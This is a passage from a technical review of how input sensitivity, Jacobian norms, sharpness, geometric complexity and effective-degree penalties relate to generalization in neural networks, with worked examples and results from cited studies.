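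ResNet-50's accuracy also fell under Pixle, from 15.56 to 3.64 percent. Pixle is an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain all of the results. However, ResNet-101's accuracy under Pixle changed irregularly, and the ViT was most accurate at its default setting.

Other studies of smoother networks found no comparable loss of robustness. Hu and colleagues used the same smoothed ReLU, without retraining, and tested it against the attacks in the standard RobustBench benchmark, with pixel changes limited to 8/255 (about 0.03). ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 0.3 to 9.3 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because they chose β on the benchmark itself and used only 1,000 images. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with about a quarter of the usual curvature. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, and accuracy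 under the strongest PGD attack rose slightly, from 16.1 to 17.7 percent. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also supports using smoother activations in networks trained on attacked images.

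## Input sensitivity as a predictor of test accuracy

Input sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. For image networks, measuring it takes less computation than measuring Lempel-Ziv complexity or total variation, and requires no labels. Several studies since 2018 have found that less sensitive networks do better on test data. This may be because simpler functions generalize better, but the same correlation could arise without any difference in complexity, because a network's confidence and the size of its outputs also affect its sensitivity.

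### The Jacobian and its norm

Each entry J_ij of the input-output Jacobian matrix, J, is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The Frobenius norm combines all the entries into one number:

‖J‖ = √(Σ J_ij²).

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. At some point, the first output has derivatives of 1 and 2 with respect to the inputs, and the second has derivatives of 0 and 1. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at that point is √(1 + 4 + 0 + 1) = √6, or about 2.4.

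Image networks have thousands of inputs, so experimenters often estimate the norm from random changes to the input. If they add independent noise with a small variance ε to every input, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖². *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar identity:

‖J‖² = average of ‖Jr‖²,

where r is a list of randomly chosen +1s and −1s. In the example, r = (1, 1) gives 3² + 1² = 10 and r = (1, −1) gives (−1)² + (−1)² = 2. Reversing all the signs changes nothing, so the average is 6, the square of the norm.

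A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The Jacobian can measure how sensitive either the logits or the probabilities are to the input. The choice matters even for a model with one input, x, and two classes. If the probability of the first class is p = sigmoid(4x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ˣ), the logit is 4x, which has a constant slope of 4, while the slope of the probability is 4p(1 − p). The table compares this model with a steeper one.

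| Model | Slope of the logit | Slope of p at x = 0 | Slope of p at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = sigmoid(4x) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| p = sigmoid(40x) | 40 | 10 | 0.0000000000000002 |

The second model's output changes ten times as fast at the class boundary, yet at x = 1 the model looks almost perfectly insensitive because its probability there is almost exactly 1. Any confident model looks insensitive in this way, however complex it is.

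Language models show the same effect. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) approximates the Jacobian norm of a model's next-token probabilities with respect to the internal values that feed its last layer. Apart from a constant, the approximation depends only on the probabilities. The approximate norm is about 25 times larger when two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent than when one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent.

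### Thousands of fully connected networks

The founding study was *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), by Novak, Bahri and colleagues at Google Brain. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, with 2 to 65 layers and 1 to 65,536 units per layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also varied the activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and size of the initial weights, and trained some networks on random labels.

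Novak and colleagues compared only networks that fitted the training data, so that a failure to learn could not explain poor test results. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks classified every training image correctly. For each one, they averaged the Jacobian norm of its probabilities over the test images and plotted this average against the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Networks with lower norms had smaller gaps. Smaller experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gave the same result. They describe the relationship as strong but give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to compare with later results.

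They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. True labels, data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images), ReLU activations and small batches each reduced both the gap and the norm. The ReLU result fits the finding in *Neural Redshift* that ReLU networks favour simple functions. But each change affects many properties of a network, so the comparisons do not show that lower sensitivity caused the smaller gap.

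Novak and colleagues also tested a second measure of complexity, the number of times a path near a test image crossed from one linear region of a ReLU network to another. This count did not generally correlate with the gap between training and test accuracy across networks of different sizes, because it depends strongly on the number of units.

Both measures depended on where in the input space Novak and colleagues took them. The function x³ sin(x) has a more complicated formula than x, but it is much flatter between −0.01 and 0.01, where it never exceeds 0.00000001. To see whether networks behave similarly, the researchers trained a 20-layer network on MNIST and followed closed loops through the space of possible images. Some loops passed through three training images, and others were random. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near the training images but stayed roughly constant along the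 random loops. It was also lower on loops through three handwritten versions of the same digit than on loops through three different digits.

Confidence probably explains part of the drop, since training pushes the probabilities on training images towards 0 or 1. It cannot explain all of it, because the function itself was also simpler near those images. The number of crossings between flat pieces fell there too, and that count does not involve the probabilities.

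### Loss at single test images

Novak and colleagues then asked whether sensitivity predicts a network's loss on individual images. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is l = −ln p. Assuming that the slopes of the logits vary little between classes and images, they show that the slope of the correct class's probability is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) = e⁻ˡ(1 − e⁻ˡ).

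| Probability of the correct class | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

A network can be as insensitive to changes in its input when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. In the experiments, the images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

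The formula also suggests another explanation for the correlation across networks. A network that generalizes well is probably right and confident on most test images, which makes its average Jacobian norm small even if its function is complex. Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Jacobian of the logits, which confidence does not shrink, predicted test performance less well, as one would expect if confidence accounted for part of the correlation.

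Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this more directly on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or some blur, and recorded how often the predicted class changed and how far the confidence moved. They prove that a prediction can change only if

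margin ≤ √2 × ‖change in the logits‖,

where the margin is the difference between the two highest logits for the original image. With a margin of 3, for example, a change of size 1 cannot alter the prediction, because √2 is only about 1.4. The margin is already known from the original output, so the extra measurements are useful only if the logits move further on wrong predictions than on right ones with the same margin.

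Kalita and Singh found that, among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the movement barely separated wrong predictions from right ones. It scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In every family of models, their combined measure of stability was also worse at finding errors than the model's highest probability, although the stability measure required many more passes through the network.

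### Sensitivity of the logits, before and after training

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran measured sensitivity at the logits to avoid the softmax. They added noise to test images and averaged the change over all the logits. They then computed S, the variance of this average across images and noise samples, and compared it with the test loss.

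In convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.97 on logarithmic scales. In a second comparison, they used versions of four well-known image networks with test accuracies of up to 87 percent. These are the correlations with test loss:

| Measure | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Forouzesh and colleagues found that sensitivity worked better when measured on logits, but Novak and colleagues had found the opposite. The studies used different architectures, and Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted loss, which depends on the size of the outputs. If a network gives the wrong class a logit of 2 and the correct class a logit of 0, its loss is ln(1 + e²), or 2.1. Doubling both logits raises the loss to 4.0 and doubles their sensitivity,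 but it doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

In one experiment on MNIST, the correlation between sensitivity S and test loss was 0.96, but its correlation with the error rate was −0.76, so less sensitive networks tended to have lower loss but make more mistakes. Forouzesh and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The correlation with loss fell to 0.84 and the correlation with the error rate became 0.09, so sensitivity still predicted loss well but not accuracy.

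Their theoretical explanation also depends on output size. They argue that S tracks variance, which is how much a network's predictions differ between training runs, and that variance makes up most of the test loss when the training loss is near zero. For K classes, they derive

test loss ≈ √[½ × (K − 1)/K × S × σ_x² / σ_ε²],

where σ_x² is the average squared input value and σ_ε² is the variance of the added noise. The derivation treats the weights as independent random numbers centred on zero, so the variance of an output is simply its average squared size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, enlarging the outputs enlarges their slopes in the same proportion. The formula could therefore work mainly because larger outputs make wrong answers more costly.

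S is also an odd measure of complexity because of how it is defined. It increases when every logit rises by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same. If one logit rises by 2 and another falls by 2, the probabilities change but the average logit does not.

Forouzesh and colleagues found that sensitivity before training also predicts the test loss after it. For a ReLU network with D inputs, K outputs and M hidden layers of H units each, whose weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they calculate

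S = (D/K) × (H/2)ᴹ × σ_ε².

A network with two hidden layers of 400 units and one with four hidden layers of 20 units have the same value of Hᴹ, where H is the number of units per layer and M is the number of hidden layers. But (H/2)ᴹ is 40,000 for the first network and 10,000 for the second. The formula therefore favours the deeper, narrower network, and the experimental results were generally consistent with this.

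This early prediction works only if the networks have no batch normalization, dropout or max-pooling, because S before training cannot reflect how such layers affect training. The networks must also start from the bell curve described above. Standard initialization methods shrink the weights of wider layers so that S starts out the same at every width, and it therefore cannot be used to predict differences in their accuracy. Without this correction, wide networks start with very large outputs, which Mehta and colleagues found reduce the accuracy of ReLU networks by disrupting training. The prediction may therefore reflect poor initialization more than a difference in complexity.

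### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the networks in these early studies were small, and none were transformers. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea by adding noise to one patch of an image at a time and measuring how often the predicted class changed. Rescaling the logits does not affect this measure, but a larger margin still lowers it.

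Five image networks trained on CIFAR-10 to similar training accuracies differed in their sensitivity to input changes. Altering a patch of an image changed the predicted class for 36.7 percent of patches in DenseNet-121 and 8.3 percent in ResNet-18, both convolutional networks, but for only 0.5 and 0.1 percent in two vision transformers. The rate was also 8.3 percent in ConvMixer, which divides images into patches as the transformers do but has no attention, so dividing images into patches does not explain the difference. Transformers were also less sensitive than LSTMs, an older kind of language network, on two sentence-comparison tasks.

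The difference was smaller in large pretrained models. On ImageNet, sensitivity was 1.9 percent for the vision transformer ViT-L/16 and 3.4 percent for the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The two models had comparable accuracy, so the less sensitive one had no clear advantage on familiar data.

Evidence from large language models is limited. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) compares ways of adapting Llama 3 to language-understanding tasks. Its proposed method had a lower Jacobian norm and performed better than in-context learning, in which the model works from examples in its prompt. The comparison covers too few methods to establish a general relationship between Jacobian norm and performance.

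For some abilities, more sensitivity may be better. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, examined 26 pretrained image encoders. The task was to match images by which shape was in which position, even though the colours differed. They used a measure based on the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the Jacobian, which are the strengths of its response in different directions:

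effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

A matrix with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has an effective rank of 4, while one with singular values of 10, 0, 0 and 0 has an effective rank of 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 10, so the norm cannot distinguish a network that responds to many kinds of input change from one that responds strongly to a single kind.

The correlation between effective rank and accuracy was 0.69. Barlow Twins, an encoder trained to avoid redundancy among its outputs, had a rank of 28.8 and matched 44.6 percent of the images correctly. The CLIP models had ranks of about 20 and scored around 13 percent, below the 25 percent expected by chance. The three best encoders were also the only ResNet-50s in the study, so architecture may have contributed to the correlation. But Chung and Kim found the same correlation among 13 versions of CLIP on a test that required matching photographs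 with captions. A model that ignores most changes to an image can lose information that some tasks require.

### Shifted data

Measuring sensitivity requires no labels, so it could help in choosing a model for unlabelled data. In an early test, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made several altered versions of each test example and measured how many the model put in the same class. They report that this measure correlated strongly with accuracy on data from sources not used in training, across more than 3,000 models and 100 pairs of training and test sources, for both images and text.

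Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions. The two vision transformers were less sensitive than the two convolutional networks and more accurate on almost every kind of damage. Training one of the transformers to be less sensitive improved its accuracy further, especially on noise and blur. Those kinds of damage are closest to the random noise used in training, so the gain may be specific to them.

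Kalita and Singh's results also suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of shift. Their stability measures added information beyond the margin on images with added noise, where the models were overconfident. But the benefit did not carry over to kinds of shift that they had not used to fit the method. Stability was also misleading on retinal scans, where many wrong predictions were stable.

### Comparison with sharpness and weight norms

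Two older predictors of generalization use the weights instead of the inputs. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and the weight norm is the overall size of the weights. In a linear model with one weight, sensitivity and sharpness are closely related. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output rises by 0.6 when either the input rises by 0.3 or the weight rises by 0.2.

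Input sensitivity and sharpness are also related in at least some transformers. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers can fit highly sensitive functions only at very sharp solutions. Vasudeva and colleagues found that training a vision transformer to be less sensitive also made its solution flatter. However, sharpness does not reliably predict how well a model generalizes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that regularized vision transformers often ended up sharper and generalized better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) compares 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and finds that its new measure of sharpness tracked the generalization gap, while the existing measures did not.

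Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combined sharpness with several measures of complexity. They looked at pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between test and training loss. A useless predictor would be wrong about half the time. These are the error rates when they measured sharpness with fairly large changes to the weights:

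| Networks compared | Weight norm (%) | Logit norm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| WideResNets without batch normalization | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| Four architectures pooled | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| Several architectures and optimizers pooled | 27.0 | 6.6 |

The weight norm predicted test accuracy within some groups of networks, but often failed to when Cheng and colleagues pooled different kinds of network. One reason is that doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next changes the weight norm but not the function the network computes. The logit norm, the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of examples, was a much better predictor across the pooled networks.

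Cheng and colleagues treat the logit norm as a measure of the function's complexity, but it does not measure how the outputs vary between neighbouring inputs. Its success as a predictor supports the suspicion that output size explains much of the link between sensitivity and loss. They did not test the Jacobian norm, so the study does not show which norm predicts better.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared sensitivity with the weight norm in a transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy rose suddenly after about 9,800 passes through the training data. Sensitivity had been falling since about pass 3,000, while the weight norm stayed flat until the rise. Sensitivity was therefore the earlier sign of progress, at least on this task.

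### Insensitive functions that are wrong

Low sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy, because a function can be flat almost everywhere and still memorize its training data. For example, a function of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, could output 0 everywhere except in a small cube around one training point, where it rises to 1. If the cube extends 0.1 in every direction, it fills 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, of the space. Even with a slope of 10 throughout the cube, the squared slope averages only about 0.00001 over the whole space. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) shows that models built from products of one-input curves can fit data in this way, with an average squared Jacobian norm that shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Measuring sensitivity only at test points would not expose such a function,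 since nearly all test points would fall in the flat region.

Some correct functions are sensitive. For yes/no inputs, sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete version of smoothness. With seven inputs, a constant function has sensitivity 0, a function that repeats the last input has sensitivity 1, and parity has sensitivity 7. A network that has learned parity must change its answer whenever any input flips, so a less sensitive network must be wrong on some combinations of inputs.

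*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes how noise in the inputs can make a sensitive target hard to learn. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three inputs are all "yes", but each recorded input has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. When all three are recorded as "yes", the chance that they are all correct is only 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so "no" is still the best guess. The best rule for the noisy data is therefore to always answer "no", which is less sensitive than the target. The study finds that transformers trained on such data typically miss the target because they are biased towards low sensitivity. LSTMs also miss it, but because they overfit the training data.

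Transformers can still learn some sensitive functions despite this preference. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that transformers cannot learn a function that returns the first bit of its input, since flipping that bit always changes the answer, but they learned it in experiments at practical input lengths.

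Novak and colleagues argued that sensitivity predicts accuracy on photographs because small changes to an image rarely change what it shows. They warned against assuming that sensitivity would also predict accuracy on tasks such as weather forecasting. Teney and colleagues found that sharper functions did better on some tabular datasets, which are probably another exception.

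## Training penalties that lower or raise complexity

The correlation between low input sensitivity and high test accuracy does not show whether one causes the other. A more direct test is to change the sensitivity during training with a regularizer and then measure accuracy. The regularizer penalizes complexity if its coefficient is positive and rewards it if the coefficient is negative. Far more is known about penalties than about rewards.

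### Adding the Jacobian norm to the loss

Drucker and LeCun penalized large derivatives with respect to the input as early as 1991. The modern version uses the input-output Jacobian J:

total loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖² over the batch,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear model, the Jacobian is just the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay. In a deep network the two differ, because the Jacobian depends on how the layers combine and on which units are active for a given image.

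The exact penalty is slow to compute because each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one output. It therefore needs a separate backward pass for every class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used the exact penalty on small networks. For larger networks, they penalized each layer separately, using one randomly chosen output per training example.

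Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the norm from a random direction v of length 1 in the space of outputs. With C classes,

‖J‖² = C × average of ‖vJ‖².

The Jacobian from the earlier example has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) and a squared norm of 6. The direction (1, 0) selects the top row and gives an estimate of 2 × (1 + 4) = 10, while (0, 1) selects the bottom row and gives 2 × 1 = 2. These two estimates average 6, as do the estimates over all possible directions. A single direction gives a poor estimate for one image, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100. With this method, training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation on MNIST and at most about twice as much on CIFAR-10.

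Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already used random directions. They also found that penalizing the Jacobian of the logits worked better than penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities, as Sokolić and colleagues had done.

### Early results on images

Sokolić and colleagues argued that the penalty should help by widening margins. If the Jacobian is small around a training image, the image must change by some minimum amount before the network's answer can change. Their bound on the generalization gap shrinks as this minimum change grows. They tested fully connected networks with two to four layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 5,000 to 50,000 training images. The Jacobian penalty beat weight decay in every comparison. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with the penalty on 20,000 images did as well as one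 trained with weight decay on 50,000.

Hoffman and colleagues found a much smaller effect on accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network on all 60,000 MNIST training images and also tested it on USPS, a set of handwritten digits from a different source. They compared the Jacobian penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Training method | Jacobian norm | MNIST accuracy (%) | USPS accuracy, shifted (%) |
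|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 32.9 | 98.9 | 80.4 |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2 | 83.3 |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6 | 81.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0 | 81.3 |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1 | 85.7 |

The Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian norm thirtyfold but left MNIST accuracy essentially unchanged. Accuracy had little room to improve at 98.9 percent, but the penalty also made no significant difference when the network was trained on only one to 30 images per digit. On USPS, weight decay helped more than the Jacobian penalty, even though it left the norm four times as high. Sensitivity therefore explains little of the difference in accuracy on shifted data. The penalty's clear benefit was on images with added noise or adversarial changes.

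Wei and Ma (2020) reported larger gains on CIFAR-10 in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*. They penalized the derivatives of the network's margin with respect to its hidden layers instead of the image, and only where these derivatives exceeded a threshold. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet, removing one helpful part of the standard training recipe at a time.

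| Change to the standard recipe | Test error without penalty (%) | Test error with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | – |
| Lower learning rate | 5.98 | 5.46 |
| No data augmentation | 10.44 | 8.25 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 6.20 | 5.57 |

In each case, the penalty recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the change. None of the penalized networks matched the accuracy of the standard recipe, and Wei and Ma did not report a run that combined the penalty with that recipe. The penalty may therefore provide some of the same benefit as ordinary good practice and add little to it.

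In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. The best of five Jacobian penalties gave 87.81 percent accuracy, compared with 87.80 percent without a penalty.

### Geometric complexity

If ordinary good practice already lowers sensitivity, an extra penalty has less to do. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, set out to show that it does. They define the geometric complexity of a network as the average squared Jacobian norm of its logits over a dataset D:

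GC = (1/|D|) × Σ ‖J(x)‖².

Geometric complexity is the same quantity that the Jacobian penalty reduces. The name comes from an earlier experiment in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021), which trained a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units on ten points in a plane. The network could have fit the points with a jagged curve, but the curve it learned was close to the shortest one possible. The length of a curve is the integral of √(1 + f′(x)²). When the slope f′ is small, the integrand is roughly 1 + f′(x)²/2, so a short curve has a low average squared slope. Geometric complexity extends this average to functions with many inputs and outputs.

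Dherin and colleagues found that many common training choices lower geometric complexity:

- standard initial weights, especially in deep networks, which start out close to the constant function zero
- weight decay, and penalties on the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix
- penalties that steer training towards flat regions of the loss
- random errors in the training labels
- high learning rates and small batches

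The effect of the learning rate follows from the size of the training steps. Gradient descent with a step size of h behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

L + (h/4) × ‖∇L‖²,

where L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. Larger steps therefore favour regions where the loss is less sensitive to the weights. Dherin and colleagues prove that low sensitivity to the weights also limits sensitivity to the inputs, provided the weight matrices do not grow too much.

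They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. All the networks reached zero training loss, and those trained with higher learning rates or smaller batches had lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. A low learning rate therefore raises complexity and reduces accuracy. This is close to the effect one would hope to see from an intervention that raises complexity, but the learning rate also changes much else about training. In Wei and Ma's experiment, a penalty on sensitivity recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to a low learning rate.

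The finding about label errors seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in networks trained on random labels. The timing of the measurements may explain the difference. Novak and colleagues compared networks that had memorized their labels. In related experiments, Dherin and colleagues measured complexity when test accuracy was highest, usually before a network memorizes wrong labels.

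Dherin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s of many widths. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate level of geometric complexity and rose on both sides, although the points were noisy. Some of the simplest networks were therefore too simple, perhaps because the narrowest could not fit the data. Penalizing geometric complexity directly increased test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 result comes from a single random seed.

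### Effective degree

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that captures how a network's output bends as well as how steeply it changes. They blend one training example gradually into another, as in the calculation of total variation, and record the network's output at several points along the way. They then fit a polynomial to these outputs:

P(t) = c₀T₀(t) + c₁T₁(t) + … + c_K T_K(t),

where t runs from −1 at one example to 1 at the other. The building blocks are Chebyshev polynomials, which make the fit numerically stable. The first four are T₀ = 1, T₁ = t, T₂ = 2t² − 1 and T₃ = 4t³ − 3t. The effective degree multiplies the size of each coefficient by its degree and adds up the results:

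ED(P) = Σ k·|c_k|.

The score for a network is the average over many pairs of examples. Two short polynomials show how it works:

| Output along the line | In Chebyshev form | Effective degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5T₀ + 0.5T₁ | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 − 1.5t + 2t³ | 0.5T₀ + 0.5T₃ | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

Both outputs start at 0 and end at 1, but the straight line rises steadily, while the cubic rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises again. A gentler cubic, 0.5 + 0.5t³, equals 0.5T₀ + 0.375T₁ + 0.125T₃, so its effective degree is only 0.75, although its ordinary degree is also 3. Doubling an output doubles its effective degree, so Zhang and colleagues also use a version normalized by dividing by Σ|c_k|.

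To test the measure, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, using three random seeds for each. The correlation between effective degree and the generalization gap was 0.94, higher than for two measures of sharpness. The weight norm correlated negatively with the gap. In CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree again correlated positively with the gap, while both sharpness measures correlated negatively. The correlations for effective degree are slightly inflated because the researchers report whichever version of it correlated best, though they gave the sharpness measures a similar advantage.

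These networks differed only in settings that Dherin and colleagues had linked to geometric complexity, and those settings could change both the effective degree and the gap without one causing the other. When Zhang and colleagues measured effective degree between images of random pixels instead of photographs, a lower degree still correlated with a smaller gap, though slightly less strongly. But when they trained a different network, a vision transformer, to have a low effective degree between such images, its accuracy did not improve. It was 87.31 percent with the penalty and 87.80 percent without it.

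### Accuracy with the effective-degree penalty

The same penalty worked much better on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues add λ × ED to the training loss, with λ positive. In classification tasks, they usually replace the network's outputs at the two ends of each line with the correct labels. Otherwise the penalty would push the network to give every image the same answer, which conflicts with learning the task early in training. The version that needs the least computation uses four points per line and a degree-3 polynomial, and it roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

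| Model and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 90.82 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, original recipe | 71.37 | 72.76 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, stronger recipe | 74.42 | 75.01 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet (familiar data) | 81.35 | 82.19 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, average of five shifted test sets | 53.69 | 55.29 |
| BERT, RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70.28 | 71.12 |
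| BERT, MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 86.74 | 87.66 |
| BERT, CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 62.31 | 62.45 |

All the figures are percentages except those for CoLA, which are correlations multiplied by 100. The language results are weak evidence because the differences on RTE and CoLA are smaller than the variation between random seeds, and because BERT is an old model, from 2018. The image results are stronger evidence. On ImageNet, the gain shrank from 1.4 to 0.6 percentage points with the stronger training recipe, which again suggests that the penalty partly substitutes for good training practice.

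With the penalty, CLIP improved on familiar data and on all five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. Accuracy rose most on the difficult photographs, from 36.63 to 39.81 percent. But the error rate fell by 4.5 percent on familiar data and by an average of 3.5 percent on the shifted sets, so the penalty did not help shifted data in particular.

In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on new levels of four video games. The complexity penalty led to higher final scores in three games and faster learning in the fourth. They applied it to the actor network but not the critic, because the expected reward that the critic estimates can change abruptly, for instance at the edge of a cliff, and the penalty might make such changes harder to learn.

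Lower complexity may not have produced these gains. The penalty makes the network process blended images, which could act as extra training data. Mixup, an older method that trains networks to give blended answers for blended images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.83 percent. The effective-degree penalty reached 90.00 percent even without the correct labels at the ends of each line, so it does more than repeat mixup. The Jacobian penalty did not improve accuracy on the same task. If simplicity caused the gain, it was simplicity along the lines between images, since low sensitivity at the images themselves was not enough.

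Karakasis and Sidiropoulos also found that it matters where a penalty is applied. Their models can memorize data while staying almost flat on average, so the researchers penalized the squared slope only inside small boxes around the training points. This consistently improved the models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their penalty on the MNIST-CIFAR collages, where networks ignore the photograph because the digit is easier to use. Test accuracy was 99.85 percent without the penalty and 99.90 percent with it. With or without the penalty, randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to 48 percent, and randomizing the photographs had no effect. The network trained without it already relied entirely on the digits, so the penalty could not increase that reliance.

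### Rewarding complexity

Zhang and colleagues did not try a negative λ, which would reward complexity, on any task, though the collages are an obvious place to test one. Their coefficients are all positive, from 0.01 for the games to 7 for the lower-compute version on CIFAR-10. The direct penalties on geometric complexity also have coefficients of zero or above. Clean tests of a reward for complexity in neural networks seem scarce, and none of these studies reports accuracy on both familiar and shifted data for such a reward. Ensembles trained to disagree do add a reward to the loss, but it is for differences between models, not for complexity.

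One reason may be that reversing the sign of a Jacobian penalty breaks the training objective. If a network already classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by 10 lowers the usual classification loss and makes the squared Jacobian norm 100 times larger. With a negative λ, training could therefore lower the total loss without limit by enlarging the logits, without changing any prediction. Effective degree avoids this problem when the polynomials are fitted to probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, so an experiment with a negative coefficient looks feasible.

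The closest result comes from a much simpler kind of model. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared coefficients).

A positive λ shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and a negative λ enlarges them. The effect depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If μ is the average squared size of the inputs along a direction, then with unlimited data the best coefficient in that direction is multiplied by

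μ / (μ + λ).

The sum of these factors is the model's effective degrees of freedom, which Kim and Oh use as their measure of complexity. Here is an example with two directions:

| λ | Factor for μ = 1 | Factor for μ = 0.1 | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 2 | 3.05 |
| −0.09 | 1.10 | 10 | 11.10 |

The reward acts mainly on the direction in which the inputs vary least. At λ = −0.1 the factor for that direction becomes infinite, and for any lower λ the problem has no sensible solution.

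With unlimited data, λ = 0 gives exactly the right coefficients, so a negative value can only do harm. Kim and Oh instead consider small datasets and a model that already shrinks its coefficients too much. They prove that a negative adjustment improves predictions if it reduces the error from excessive shrinkage by more than it increases the error from noise. This happens when much of the useful information lies in the weak directions. Their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data found a benefit in those cases but not in general.

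Rewarding complexity does improve accuracy here, but we can learn little from this example about the simplicity bias of neural networks. The model computes a linear function for every value of λ, so the reward never produces a more irregular function in place of a smoother one. The theory also covers only familiar data.

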